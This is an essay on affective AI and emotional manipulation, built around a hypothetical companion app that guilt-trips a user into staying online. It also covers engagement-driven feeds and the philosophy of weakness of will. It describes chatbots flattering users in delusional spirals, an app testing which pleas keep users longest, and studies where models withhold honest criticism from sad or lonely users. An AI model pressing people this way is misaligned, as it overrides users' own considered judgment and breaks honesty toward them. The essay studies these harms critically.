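# Emotional manipulation by affective AI: systems that strengthen impulses against a person's will

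## Affective AI and the worry about impulses

Affective AI is artificial intelligence that detects, provokes or imitates human emotion. It includes software that reads a driver's face, chatbots that console people, and companion apps sold as friends, partners or confidants. Engineers have worked on such systems since the 1990s, mostly hoping to make computers easier to use. Almost from the start, some engineers also worried that a machine able to influence people's feelings could get them to do things they think they should not do.

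In a hypothetical case, Ana has decided to stop chatting with her companion app at eleven because she has work in the morning. At eleven she types goodnight, and the app replies that it will be lonely without her and asks whether she really has to go. She stays for another forty minutes, though she thinks the whole time that she should log off.

It is not obvious what the app did wrong, if anything. It made Ana feel something, probably a mix of guilt and tenderness, and she stayed because of that feeling rather than because of a reason she had weighed and found good. Nobody forced her, since she could have closed the app with one tap and nothing bad would have followed. Perhaps nobody lied to her either. She knows that she is chatting with software, and if a friend had asked her whether software gets lonely, she would have said no, or that she doubted it. Friends do this to each other at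 the end of most parties, and few people call it an injury. So either Ana's evening is as innocent as a friend's "one more drink", or something about the app makes a difference, and that difference is hard to explain. Whether the app manipulated her depends on the definition of "manipulation", which philosophers dispute.

An impulse is a felt push towards doing something now. It may agree with what a person thinks best (the urge to get out of a smoky room) or conflict with it. Ana's considered judgment is what she thinks best after weighing the reasons she accepts. In the goodnight case, she judges that she should go to bed. Her will is her capacity to decide, and to keep to the decision when an impulse conflicts with it. Here she follows the impulse against her judgment. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how that can happen, but most people recognise the experience.

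The worry about impulses concerns the original story, in which Ana continues to think she should sleep but stays up because a product made talking feel more pressing. It doesn't apply if she reads the message, thinks again and concludes that tonight she would rather talk than sleep. That may be a poor choice, but she is acting on her own judgment. The worry also doesn't apply if she never settled on a bedtime, because the message then doesn't conflict with any decision she has made.

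### From affective computing to affective AI

The computer scientist Rosalind Picard, in the 1995 MIT Media Laboratory technical report *Affective Computing*, defined the field as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". In a book of the same title, Picard (1997) added "deliberately" before "influences". A designer who writes the line about loneliness influences Ana's feelings deliberately, but a language model that reproduces the line because human goodbyes are full of such lines may influence her just as much without anyone having planned it. The 1995 definition suits present systems better, since many of them stir emotions without being designed to.

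Picard based the argument for the field partly on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with frontal-lobe damage and an impaired ability to feel. These patients spent inordinate amounts of time on choices that other people make easily. Picard concluded that too little emotion can wreck reasoning just as too much can. In the goodnight case, Ana's decision to stop at eleven presumably involved feeling too, such as dread of another tired morning. If Picard is right, the app's fault was not that it brought feeling into a matter for reason.

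One of the report's examples is a computer piano teacher that would watch the pupil's face as well as listen to the playing. When it detected frustration and many errors, it would slow down and offer encouragement. Picard noted that the best human teachers know frustration usually comes before quitting. This is uncomfortably close to the goodnight case, because both systems respond to a person who is about to stop by acting on that person's feelings to keep the session going. The difference is that the pupil wants to learn the piano. A technique for keeping people at something may therefore be harmless in itself, and one has to ask what the person has decided to do.

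In another scenario, Picard described a colleague who turns up very late for an important engagement. The person waiting is furious, and either lashes out or forgives depending on whether the latecomer looks carefree or stricken. "A small communication of emotion can change an entire course of behavior," Picard wrote. The 1997 book has a chapter on ethical concerns, and Tuschling and Weber-Guskar, in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, count manipulation among the dangers it discussed. But Picard set aside how people come to feel about their computers, which is the main question for companion apps.

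Tuschling and Weber-Guskar write that computers can now detect, stimulate and simulate emotions. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. Detection means inferring what people feel from their faces, voices, pulses or words; Smart Eye, which makes driver-monitoring systems, advertises such technology. Stimulating emotion requires no sensor, as any film shows. ChatGPT does it whenever a reply cheers or consoles the reader, though most people use it for information or work. One respondent in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), a collection of comments from people who use AI socially, wrote that AI "uses words that uplift me and motivate me to be better".

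A system goes further when it takes part in an emotional exchange. It responds to a person's feelings by displaying feelings, the person responds to that display, and the exchange continues, perhaps for months. Nomi, a companion app whose makers advertise "memory and a soul", is designed for this, and Ana's app is of the same type. Her app may detect very little, since the word "goodnight" is enough to prompt its plea, but the plea works on her because she cares about their relationship.

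### How the ethical concern developed

In 2011 the philosophers Peter Goldie and Sabine Döring and the psychologist Roddy Cowie wrote a chapter on ethics for the handbook of HUMAINE, a European research network on emotion and computing. They distinguished two ways a machine can use emotion to persuade. It can appeal to feelings people already have, as a television advertisement for a holiday does, or it can simulate emotion so that the user responds emotionally and acts on the response. They thought the second way was less familiar, and took the Tamagotchi, a digital toy pet that children tend, as evidence that it could be highly effective and possibly harmful. Ana's app simulates emotion. If it had written that she'd had a hard day and deserved some company, it would have been appealing to feelings she already had.

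The chapter raises a question about disclosure with a hypothetical medical system that uses emotional persuasion to get more truthful answers from patients than a doctor could. A patient who does not know how the system works might fairly complain that it undermined his autonomy, meaning roughly his capacity to examine his motives and act on those he accepts as his own. The hospital could explain the technique to him first, but Goldie, Döring and Cowie noted that it might then stop working. In the goodnight case, however, Ana knows that the loneliness is a display and stays anyway. If her story is at all realistic, explaining the technique does not always stop it from working.

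None of the three was hostile to the technology. They pointed out that people already put up with machines that simulate emotion badly, such as recorded apologies that make callers on hold angrier. Better emotional design could spare people much of this irritation.

A British group tried to turn the concern into a rule. Boden, Bryson and colleagues drafted five principles in 2010 at a meeting convened by two UK research councils, put them online in 2011, and formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). The general-audience version of the fourth principle states in part that "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users". The semi-legal version prohibits deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users and calls for a robot's machine nature to be transparent.

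In their commentary on this principle, Boden and colleagues anticipated companion apps rather well. They welcomed robot toys that comfort people who cannot keep pets, but feared that once an owner was attached, the manufacturer could claim that the robot had needs or desires, and the owner or the family might end up paying for them. Ana's evening follows the same pattern of attachment followed by a claimed need, except that she gives time instead of money.

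Their remedy fits Ana less well. They wanted to guarantee users a way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the robot really is, but Ana already knows. She is also not vulnerable in any obvious sense. The group found this principle the hardest of the five to express, and offered all five as a contribution to debate, without claiming legal force. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) called the fourth principle a step in the right direction but wanted a more detailed account of deception. Even a very good account might not cover Ana's case, because she is not deceived.

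The principle refers to robots, and a chat app has no body, but Cowie argued in *Ethical issues in affective computing* that anyone who accepts the principles for robots could hardly deny that they apply to virtual agents. Cowie also described a fear among researchers at the time that a computer with flawless logic, endless patience, no conscience and the ability to manipulate emotion could be "an almost irresistible persuader". The patience may matter most to Ana, because the app, unlike her or a friend who begs her to stay, does not get tired.

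Cowie could offer some reassurance at the time, because the systems engineers could then build had very few possible actions by human standards, and a builder specified which to take and when. A present-day chatbot, by contrast, composes a new reply to whatever a person types, and its makers have not read the reply in advance. It is also available at all hours, which can comfort a person at midnight but can also keep her up. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar accordingly see the major challenges today in language models that communicate emotionally and are always available. They cite research in which social chatbots eased loneliness and sometimes helped with mild mental health problems, and other research in which chatbots encouraged suicidal tendencies or got people addicted.

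### How many people use AI for company

Survey results for the United States range from 4% to 27%, depending on what the researchers count. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 4% of adults said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The share who use them for emotional support is about twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

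The high figure comes from Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), which found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. These interactions are mostly with general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, rather than companion apps like Nomi. They include asking for advice on important life issues and rehearsing awkward situations. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) counts anyone who has used a language model for "social, emotional and personal purposes" as an AI companion user. Someone who once asked a chatbot how to word an apology might qualify, but would probably not tell Pew that they use chatbots for companionship.

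The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 1,000 of these users follow-up questions in May 2026. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 31% of them consider their chatbot a friend, and 39% have told AI things they would not tell other people. Because these users make up 27% of adult internet users, about 8% of adult internet users consider a chatbot a friend, which is not so far from Pew's 4%. These figures suggest that somewhere between one in 25 and one in 12 American adults treat an AI system as company, and that a larger group confides in one from time to time.

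The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12, and more than a third of 9-year-olds, have used one of these systems, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. These figures count chatbots of every kind as well as companions, so they measure exposure rather than attachment.

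The American public leans towards worry. A Pew report on a June survey of 3,488 adults found that more people think chatbots hurt those who seek such support than think they help (Yam, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026). On loneliness, 39% thought chatbots hurt and 19% thought they help (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). These are opinions about other people's lives, and none of the figures, on use or on opinion, measures how often someone stays in a conversation against their own judgment. Studies of companion apps' farewell messages provide more direct evidence of that.

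### Accuracy, privacy and truth

Much criticism of affective AI concerns problems other than Ana's, and it is easy to assume wrongly that fixing one of them would also fix hers.

One worry about affective AI is that it is inaccurate. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her team, whose work Tuschling and Weber-Guskar summarise, found too little evidence that particular facial expressions reliably go with particular emotions. Software that assumes such a link will misjudge people, and the harm can be grave when an employer or a border guard acts on the result. Cowie recalled the lie detector, which was much more likely to stigmatise the innocent than to find the guilty. But Ana's app did not misread her, and greater accuracy would if anything make her position worse, because an app that could detect when she was wavering could time its plea to that moment.

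Emotional privacy is closer to the worry about impulses. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar point out that insight into states a person wants to keep private, or is not even aware of, makes that person easier to manipulate. But either problem can occur without the other. A company could send the same fixed sentence to every user who types goodnight, keep no record of anyone's mood, and still keep Ana in the conversation for forty more minutes. Another company could log her every sigh and never act on it, which would give her a complaint about privacy but not about being kept up late.

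False information is the hardest to separate, because the line about loneliness looks false if the app feels nothing. Cowie doubted that people normally take signs of emotion as claims about an inner state, since nobody accuses a doll or the *Mona Lisa* of lying. But Cowie thought people do object when such signs mislead them about how a system will behave, as when a show of caring leads someone to rely on help the system cannot give. Ana may be a little deceived in that way, since she might half expect the app to be cold with her tomorrow.

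But suppose the company removes every false statement. At eleven the app now replies, truthfully, that Ana was just getting to the best part of her story and usually stays until midnight. She still thinks she should be asleep, but she keeps typing.

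## How a system can strengthen an impulse

The truthful reply keeps Ana typing because it makes her eager to finish her story. Emotions push people towards particular kinds of action. Fear, for example, makes them want to get away, and anger makes them want to confront somebody. Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, add that these pushes take priority over a person's other motives. So a system that raises a feeling will often strengthen an impulse too, but the reasons against acting on it, such as Ana's alarm at seven, stay as good as they were.

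A system can strengthen an impulse in five steps. It detects signs of a feeling, predicts what the person tends to do in that state, chooses content that triggers or intensifies the feeling, delivers the content when the person's resolve is low, and learns from the result. The signs can come from faces, voices, pulses, words, typing and scrolling. Many systems skip some of the steps. For example, when every user gets the same fixed plea, a designer has chosen it in advance and the software only has to deliver it.

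### A feed that keeps an angry user longer

Suppose that Tom opens a social media app, meaning to look at it for five minutes before he starts work. He stops at a post that mocks people who vote as he does and writes an angry comment. The platform records how long the post stayed on his screen and that he replied, though it can't see his face. Engineers call such behaviour engagement, which *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) defines broadly enough to include time spent looking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

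The next time Tom opens the app, the system estimates how likely he is to reply to or linger on each post it could show him, based on what he and similar users did before. It can do this without any part labeled "anger". Posts that insult Tom's side resemble the one that held his attention, so they get high scores and go to the top of his feed, where they make him angry again.

Twitter's ranking had roughly this effect. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged the emotions in each tweet. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a moderate difference), and more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 each. Users also felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness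 when reading the algorithm's picks. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that people return to what makes them feel good.

For each tweet, the survey also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. A survey answer is closer to a considered judgment than an angry reply is, though it still isn't quite one.

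Timing also matters. Tom can probably leave the app at nine in the morning, when he has a meeting ahead of him, but he is worse at leaving it at eleven at night, when a push notification can still reach him. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the governance of human-like AI, argues that when people's capacity to regulate emotion is under strain, small differences in the tone or timing of a reply have outsized effects. This applies to the bereaved, long-term carers and anyone else under such strain, with or without a diagnosis. The argument is about regulating emotion, but keeping to a decision while upset presumably draws on the same capacity. A system that tests sending times will settle on late notifications if they bring more people back than midday ones, even if it has no data on who is tired.

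The system then uses Tom's angry reply as evidence about what to show him next. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each user's "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects, with the feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts into the "For You" feed if they conflicted with the user's values than if they agreed with them. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, explained that people engage with posts out of anger as well as agreement, and that platforms treat both as a wish for more. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, but Ziv Epstein, the first author, told 404 Media (*X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*) that there was some evidence that the algorithm learns more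 from replies than from more common signals.

Ranking of this kind keeps people on a platform longer. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that moving users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement. But these comparisons change the whole feed, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from anger. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports an experiment that isolates it better. People whose feeds no longer contained hostile political posts spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, though the drop in engagement was slight.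 Anger therefore seems to be a small part of what keeps the average user on a platform, though it may be a much larger part for Tom.

### Emotional affordances

A platform can strengthen Tom's impulse even without a model of Tom. Steinert and Dennis (2022), in *Emotions and Digital Well-Being*, explain this with the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that an environment offers to a particular creature, as a cave offers shelter. They define emotional affordances as properties of social media that are likely to induce an emotional state or emotion-related behaviour, such as expressing an emotion or reacting to someone else's. What a button affords depends on the user and what they care about as well as on its design, so the same feature can leave one user unmoved and enrage another.

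They describe four such affordances. Social media makes emotion easy to express. In 2016, for example, Facebook added reactions for love, laughter, sadness and anger alongside its "like" button. It also makes emotion easy to share, which lets feelings spread between users, and research they cite found that anger travels faster and reaches more people than other emotions. Social media makes emotional content easy to consume, because notifications pull people back and the apps keep them logged in. Finally, it makes everything easy to evaluate, with running counts of likes that can leave people elated or ashamed.

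Several of these work by making it easier to act on a feeling. In 1985, a man furious at a newspaper had to find paper, an envelope and a stamp before he could complain, and by then he had often calmed down. Tom's reply box is directly under the insult, so he can respond before he has had time to reconsider, even if he is no angrier than the newspaper reader. Short text also suits some feelings better than others. Steinert and Dennis point out that outrage fits into a brief post, while remorse and embarrassment take more explaining.

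Steinert and Dennis think that people also use social media to manage their own moods, for instance by posting good news to enjoy it more, and that platforms do not simply control their users. If Tom opened the app because he wanted a good argument, he came for the anger. It conflicts with his judgment only because he had decided to stay for only five minutes.

### What conversation adds

A feed can only select from what other people have posted, whereas a chatbot composes a reply for one person and can display a feeling about that person. Díaz and Blatter argue that an emotional expression both communicates that someone is in a certain state and makes an appeal to whoever perceives it. Crying is an appeal for help, shouting is a warning to back off, and smiling is an invitation to join in. So when Ana's app writes that it will be lonely, the message works as a request even before the app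 asks whether she really has to go.

Díaz and Blatter argue that people's reasons to respond to an emotional expression come from whatever reliably goes with it, such as behaviour that will follow, an evaluation worth hearing, a feeling or a goal. They therefore reject the idea that Ana can ignore the request because the loneliness isn't real. A child who throws a tantrum because he wants sweets for dinner is really angry, but his parents still have no good reason to give in. And if a robot always frowns before it attacks, people should back away when it frowns, whether or not it feels anger.

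On this account, Ana has little reason to stay. Nothing bad will follow if she leaves, and Díaz and Blatter knew of no AI system with goals that correspond to basic needs such as companionship. They consider it indeterminate whether AI systems have feelings, though they allow that caution might give people some reason to respond. But an appeal can move someone who has almost no reason to act on it. Ana learned to respond to sadness long before she used a chatbot, and she does so before she can ask herself whether the chatbot is really sad. Díaz and Blatter add that developers may have an incentive to give an app a real goal of companionship, since this could make it more engaging. A user might then have some moral reason to respond, and it would be harder to say that Ana was simply wrong to stay.

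*Affective Artificial Agents as sui generis Affective Artifacts* (Facchin and Zanotti, 2024) offers another explanation of why the app is hard to leave. People manage their feelings with objects such as teddy bears, photograph albums and engagement rings, which philosophers call affective artifacts. Owners often come to feel that such an object is part of themselves. Facchin and Zanotti argue that affective artificial agents, meaning AI-powered robots or software designed for emotional interaction, are different because users cannot reshape them deeply and the agents can act without the user starting the interaction. Replika, a companion app, is designed to contact its users daily.

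Users seem to see these agents as separate from themselves. Facchin and Zanotti cite interviews with regular Replika users, none of whom described the chatbot as part of themselves, though they typically said they would be sad to lose it. This is weak evidence, since people may not volunteer such a thought in an interview. But when the company restricted erotic role-play in 2023, users on Reddit also compared the change to losing a friend or having a lobotomised partner. Seeing the agent this way may help explain the strength of Ana's impulse. To close the app, she has to turn down a request from what feels like somebody, whereas she can put down a teddy bear without refusing it anything.

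Knowing that she is talking to software doesn't remove that feeling. Facchin and Zanotti argue that an affective agent works only if the user stops paying attention to its lack of emotion and experiences a warm exchange. They call this emotional transparency. Similarly, people watching a play know that the actor isn't dying, and some cry anyway. But unlike the actor, the software can prompt her to stay longer.

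Flattery and mirroring can make sending another message attractive in itself, since someone who gets this response to every idea may well want to offer one more. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) found that, in conversations that went badly wrong, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user and 36.3% were reflective summaries, which restate what the user has just said. The chatbots often did both at once, rephrasing a remark and then telling the user how important it was. The percentages in ordinary chats may be much lower.

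Memory lets a system tailor its appeals to the user. Facchin and Zanotti report that Replika stores facts about its user, such as a dislike of broccoli or a habit of working late, uses them in later conversations, and keeps a diary of important exchanges. Ana's app might remember that she once sat up worrying about her sister, and ask after the sister at eleven. It could also write that it has been meaning to tell her something, but that it can wait. This would leave her in suspense, as a television serial does at the end of an episode. In a conversation, leaving would also feel rude, because the confidence appears to be meant for her alone.

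### How a user's mood changes a chatbot's judgment

A chatbot can also strengthen an impulse by saying nothing against it. If Ana told a sensible friend that she had been up past midnight all week, the friend would probably tell her to go to bed. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models become less willing to say such things when they have information about a user's mood. Sycophancy here means that a model gives a more pleasing judgment when it addresses the person concerned than when it discusses a stranger.

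The researchers took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. They asked seven models to comment on each post as if a third person had written it, using five differently worded prompts, and counted the majority verdict. Then they gave each model the same text as a message from its user. GPT-4.1 sorted all the responses by stance, and its labels agreed well with those of three human experts on a sample of 140.

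On the quarrels, the models often dropped their criticism when they addressed the user. The share of "in the wrong" verdicts they withheld ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. Shifts towards harsher verdicts were much rarer. The wording of the prompts may explain some of this gap. The prompts about a third person asked for comment on that person's actions, while the user's message contained only the post, so a model may not have treated it as a request for a verdict.

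That explanation doesn't account for the effect of mood, because the researchers compared user messages that differed only in what the model was told about the user's feelings. A line such as "The user has been feeling sad lately" was enough to change the response. Averaged over the seven models, loneliness raised the rate of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Joy had the smallest effect of the seven moods tested, so most of the loneliness effect seems to come from mentioning any mood at all, and about five points from loneliness itself. The effect also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 17 to 25 points depending on the mood. Claude shifted little when the mood appeared in a background description, but by 16 points when users said in the conversation that they were distressed.

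When sad, angry or lonely users shared the unpopular opinions, the models mostly became vague. They restated the opinion, called the issue complex or turned to the user's feelings, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. When users were angry, GPT-4o's rate of retreating from disagreement to no stance rose by 63 percentage points, though this rate covers only the roughly 38 posts it had initially disagreed with.

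The experiment had no live users and looked at one reply at a time, so it doesn't show that softer answers change how anyone acts. It also used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. But it shows a system changing its reply in response to a feeling, presumably without anyone deciding that lonely people should hear less criticism. If Ana mentions her loneliness along with her late nights, the system may tell her that her feelings make sense and not mention sleep.

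### The objection that machines read emotion badly

Recent evidence is mixed on how well these systems recognise people's emotions, and it depends on what counts as recognising an emotion. The question matters because an obvious objection is that the systems are too bad at recognising emotions to influence them much.

*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser et al., 2026) re-examines a test in which AI models rate 2,500 portraits for 40 emotions. The test's creators had concluded that general-purpose models did no better on average than guessing. But their main prompt required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected only three had to list 22 others. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability that the model assigned to "yes". On the five emotions that psychology experts agree about most, including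 anger and amusement, eleven models' agreement with an individual expert averaged 0.553, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts averaged 0.468.

On those five emotions, the models now agree with an expert more closely than a second expert does. On all 40, the experts barely agree among themselves (0.20), so there is rarely an agreed answer to judge a model against. The method also helped only slightly on photographs of real people posing expressions. The 2,500 portraits were AI-generated, so there were no real feelings behind the expressions. The test measures whether a model judges a face as an expert would, which is useful, but not whether it can tell what a person feels.

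Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, came closer to that by asking 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Strangers and five language models then tried to guess the labels. Their F1 scores combine the share of the writer's emotions they found with the share of their guesses that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored 0.40, strangers of the writer's own age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other strangers scored 0.28. The models, though now old, did better than the human strangers, but no group did well.

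The objection is right that a system will often be wrong about what Ana feels, but this matters less than it seems to, because the system can find out what works on her without knowing why. Suppose her app's makers try three replies to "goodnight", each on 10,000 users picked at random, and count how many are still typing ten minutes later. They find 5% still typing after "Sleep well", 9% after the remark about the best part of the story, and 14% after the line about loneliness. With groups this large, chance would rarely shift any of these figures by as much as one percentage point. The company can then send everybody the line about loneliness without knowing whether it works through guilt, tenderness or curiosity.

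A more refined system would choose a reply for each user. It would estimate P(stay | s, r), the probability that a user stays given the signals *s* (the hour, her last few messages, how she responded last week) and the reply *r*, and send the reply with the highest value. The formula doesn't include emotion, so if typing speed predicts who gives in to a plea, the system can use it without classifying anyone as sad. Farina observes in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that recognising the target's emotions before and after an attempt would help a manipulator check that it had worked. The app can more simply check whether Ana is still there.

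Trial and error needs many users or many evenings, and a reply that works on average can still backfire. In the example, 86% of people left anyway, and some of them may have found the plea creepy enough to delete the app. A company that looked only at the next ten minutes would miss those deletions, while one that tracked subscriptions over a year might drop the plea. But neither measure separates people who changed their minds about leaving from people who, like Ana, stayed while thinking they should go.

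## Weakness of will, compulsion and self-control

The company's records show that Ana kept typing until 11:40, but not why. At least four things could have happened to her when she read the plea.

She may have changed her mind for good reasons. Perhaps she remembered that her first meeting had moved to the afternoon, so another forty minutes would do her little harm. Or her judgment may have shifted temporarily, so that one late night seemed harmless to her as she read but no longer did by the time she brushed her teeth. She may instead have stayed while thinking the whole time that she should go, which is clear-eyed weakness of will, or akrasia. Or she may have been unable to leave because the impulse was too strong for any effort she could have made, which would be compulsion.

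If Ana changed her mind for good reasons, nothing defeated her will. In the other versions an impulse defeated it, but people tend to blame weakness and excuse compulsion. Some philosophers have also denied that anyone ever freely and knowingly acts against their own better judgment. If they are right, the story as Ana tells it is false.

### Can people act against a judgment they still hold?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who believes a better course is open will carry on with a worse one. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, reached much the same conclusion by an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to go to bed" is to guide conduct, so it has to answer the question "What shall I do?" Hare thought that only a command to oneself, "Let me go to bed", could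 answer it, so anyone who sincerely makes the judgment also accepts the command. Sincerely accepting a command means carrying it out, if the time has come and one is able to. Ana did not go to bed, so on Hare's account she either couldn't go or didn't really think she ought to.

Hare's example of inability was Medea, whom he took to be helpless against her own passions. In other cases, he thought, people who say "I ought to" mean only that most people would say they ought to. Some talk about bedtimes is surely like this. But J. L. Austin, Hare's contemporary, described a case that fits neither explanation. At a college dinner, the ice cream is divided into one segment per person, and Austin takes two, perhaps against his principles. He doesn't lose control or snatch at the dish. People often give in to temptation, Austin wrote, "with calm and even with finesse". Ana could be just as calm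 at 11:20 and sincerely think that she should be asleep.

Hare defended his view by arguing that it is worse to deny any necessary connection between judging something best and doing it. If there were no such connection, thinking it best to leave but staying anyway should be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest on the beach but picking up another. Yet people find it odd to act against one's own judgment about what is best, and nobody is puzzled by the choice of stone.

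Donald Davidson tried in 1970 to keep the connection and still allow for weakness. He accepted two principles:

- If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do *a* if she does either of them intentionally.
- If a person judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Together these principles seem to imply that Ana will go to bed, since she judges bed better, so she wants it more, so she goes. Davidson avoided this result by distinguishing two judgments that sound alike. "All things considered, bed is better" states how a body of reasons bears on a choice, while "bed is better" is a conclusion. A detective can likewise think that all the evidence so far points to the colonel and still not conclude that the colonel did it. Davidson's principles apply only to the conclusion. Ana can therefore see that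 her reasons, taken together, favour bed without concluding that bed is better, and so she can stay.

In Davidson's view she doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational because she breaks what he called the principle of continence, the rule that you should do what you judge best given all the relevant reasons you have. She has a reason to stay, such as the pleasure of the conversation, but by her own judgment she has no reason to stay rather than go.

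Most later philosophers have thought that Davidson's theory leaves out the hardest cases. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early the next morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he doesn't: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam has concluded that abstaining would be best, but Davidson's theory implies that he couldn't conclude this and still choose to drink. If a friend texted Ana at 11:20 to ask why she was still up, she might well answer as Sam does.

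A simpler response is to give up the second principle. Alfred Mele argues that the strength of a desire does not always match how highly a person values its object, and that people are often drawn to immediate rewards more strongly than they think those rewards deserve. This fits the goodnight case better than Hare's theory or Davidson's. The plea made Ana keener to stay without giving her any new reason that she found convincing, which is possible only if the strength of her desire need not match her judgment. But Mele's view raises a problem, because if a desire can move Ana whatever she thinks of it, she may not have been free to leave at all.

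### Giving up a resolution too readily

Richard Holton thinks this debate is about the wrong thing. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) describes a man who accepts every argument against eating meat and cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop. He is inconsistent, but few people would call him weak-willed. They would use the term for a man who keeps vowing to give up meat and then keeps giving in and eating steak. The second man lacks the ability to keep a resolution, which Holton defines as an intention that people form partly to resist desires they expect to have later.

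Holton holds that people show weakness of will when they unreasonably revise a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. Some revisions are reasonable. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days out of curiosity, then drinks after one because the thirst is terrible, is being sensible. Ana's decision to stop at eleven is presumably a resolution, since she made it knowing that she would want to go on. She could reasonably have dropped it if her sister had rung in distress, but a chatbot's line about being lonely is a much weaker reason.

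Holton's definition also covers cases where a person's judgment shifts briefly. If Ana persuades herself at eleven that one late night is harmless, she isn't acting against her judgment at that time, but she has still abandoned her resolution because of the kind of feeling it was supposed to withstand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her argument, Alison McIntyre thinks that people who rationalise like this are usually in a worse state than people who give in and admit it. If so, an app that talks Ana into believing that sleep is overrated does her a further harm by changing her judgment, which a plea would have left intact.

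In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May (2012) ran experiments on how people use the phrase "weakness of will". They concluded that neither Holton's earlier definition nor Mele's was quite right, and that several factors affect whether people apply the phrase.

Holton explains how resolutions fail by distinguishing between rehearsing a resolution and reconsidering it. People rehearse a resolution when they remind themselves of it without putting it in doubt. To reconsider it, they must suspend it, and under strong temptation a suspended resolution seldom survives. The desire may overwhelm the person's judgment, corrupt it, or move the person to act before completing any judgment. Holton describes willpower as the effort of refusing to reconsider.

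Such an effort is possible because revising a resolution takes several steps, which a person can decline to take. For the same reason, most people can easily obey an instruction not to do a long multiplication. The effort doesn't require keeping a thought out of one's head, such as the thought of the number two, which is nearly impossible to do on instruction. Ana can't help reading the message, but she could avoid weighing up how tired she would really be on six hours' sleep.

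Holton finds support in the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see either reward did far worse than children who could see neither, although Mischel had expected the sight of the two cookies to help them wait. Some of the best waiters covered their eyes or sang to themselves, and one took a nap. Holton argues that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider whether to wait.

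If Holton is right, "Do you really have to go?" is likely to be effective because it prompts Ana to reopen the one question she needed to leave closed. The truthful remark that she was just getting to the best part of her story mainly makes staying more tempting.

### Could Ana have left?

Nothing outside Ana kept her in the conversation, but it is harder to establish whether she could have brought herself to leave. *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?* (Gorman, 2023) describes the orthodox view that compulsive urges, unlike weak-willed ones, are irresistible. The philosopher Gary Watson challenged defenders of this view to explain how the two differ, since the person fails to resist in both cases.

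Suppose Ana judged that she should go but made no effective effort to. If she decided the effort wasn't worth it, she had changed her judgment. If she misjudged how much effort she would need, she made a mistake, which is different from being weak. The remaining explanation seems to be that she was unable to resist, in which case her weakness was compulsion.

Watson's own solution was to compare people with a normal standard of self-control. Weak people give in to desires that they could have resisted if they had developed the ordinary capacities for self-control, while compelled people face desires that they could not have resisted even with those capacities.

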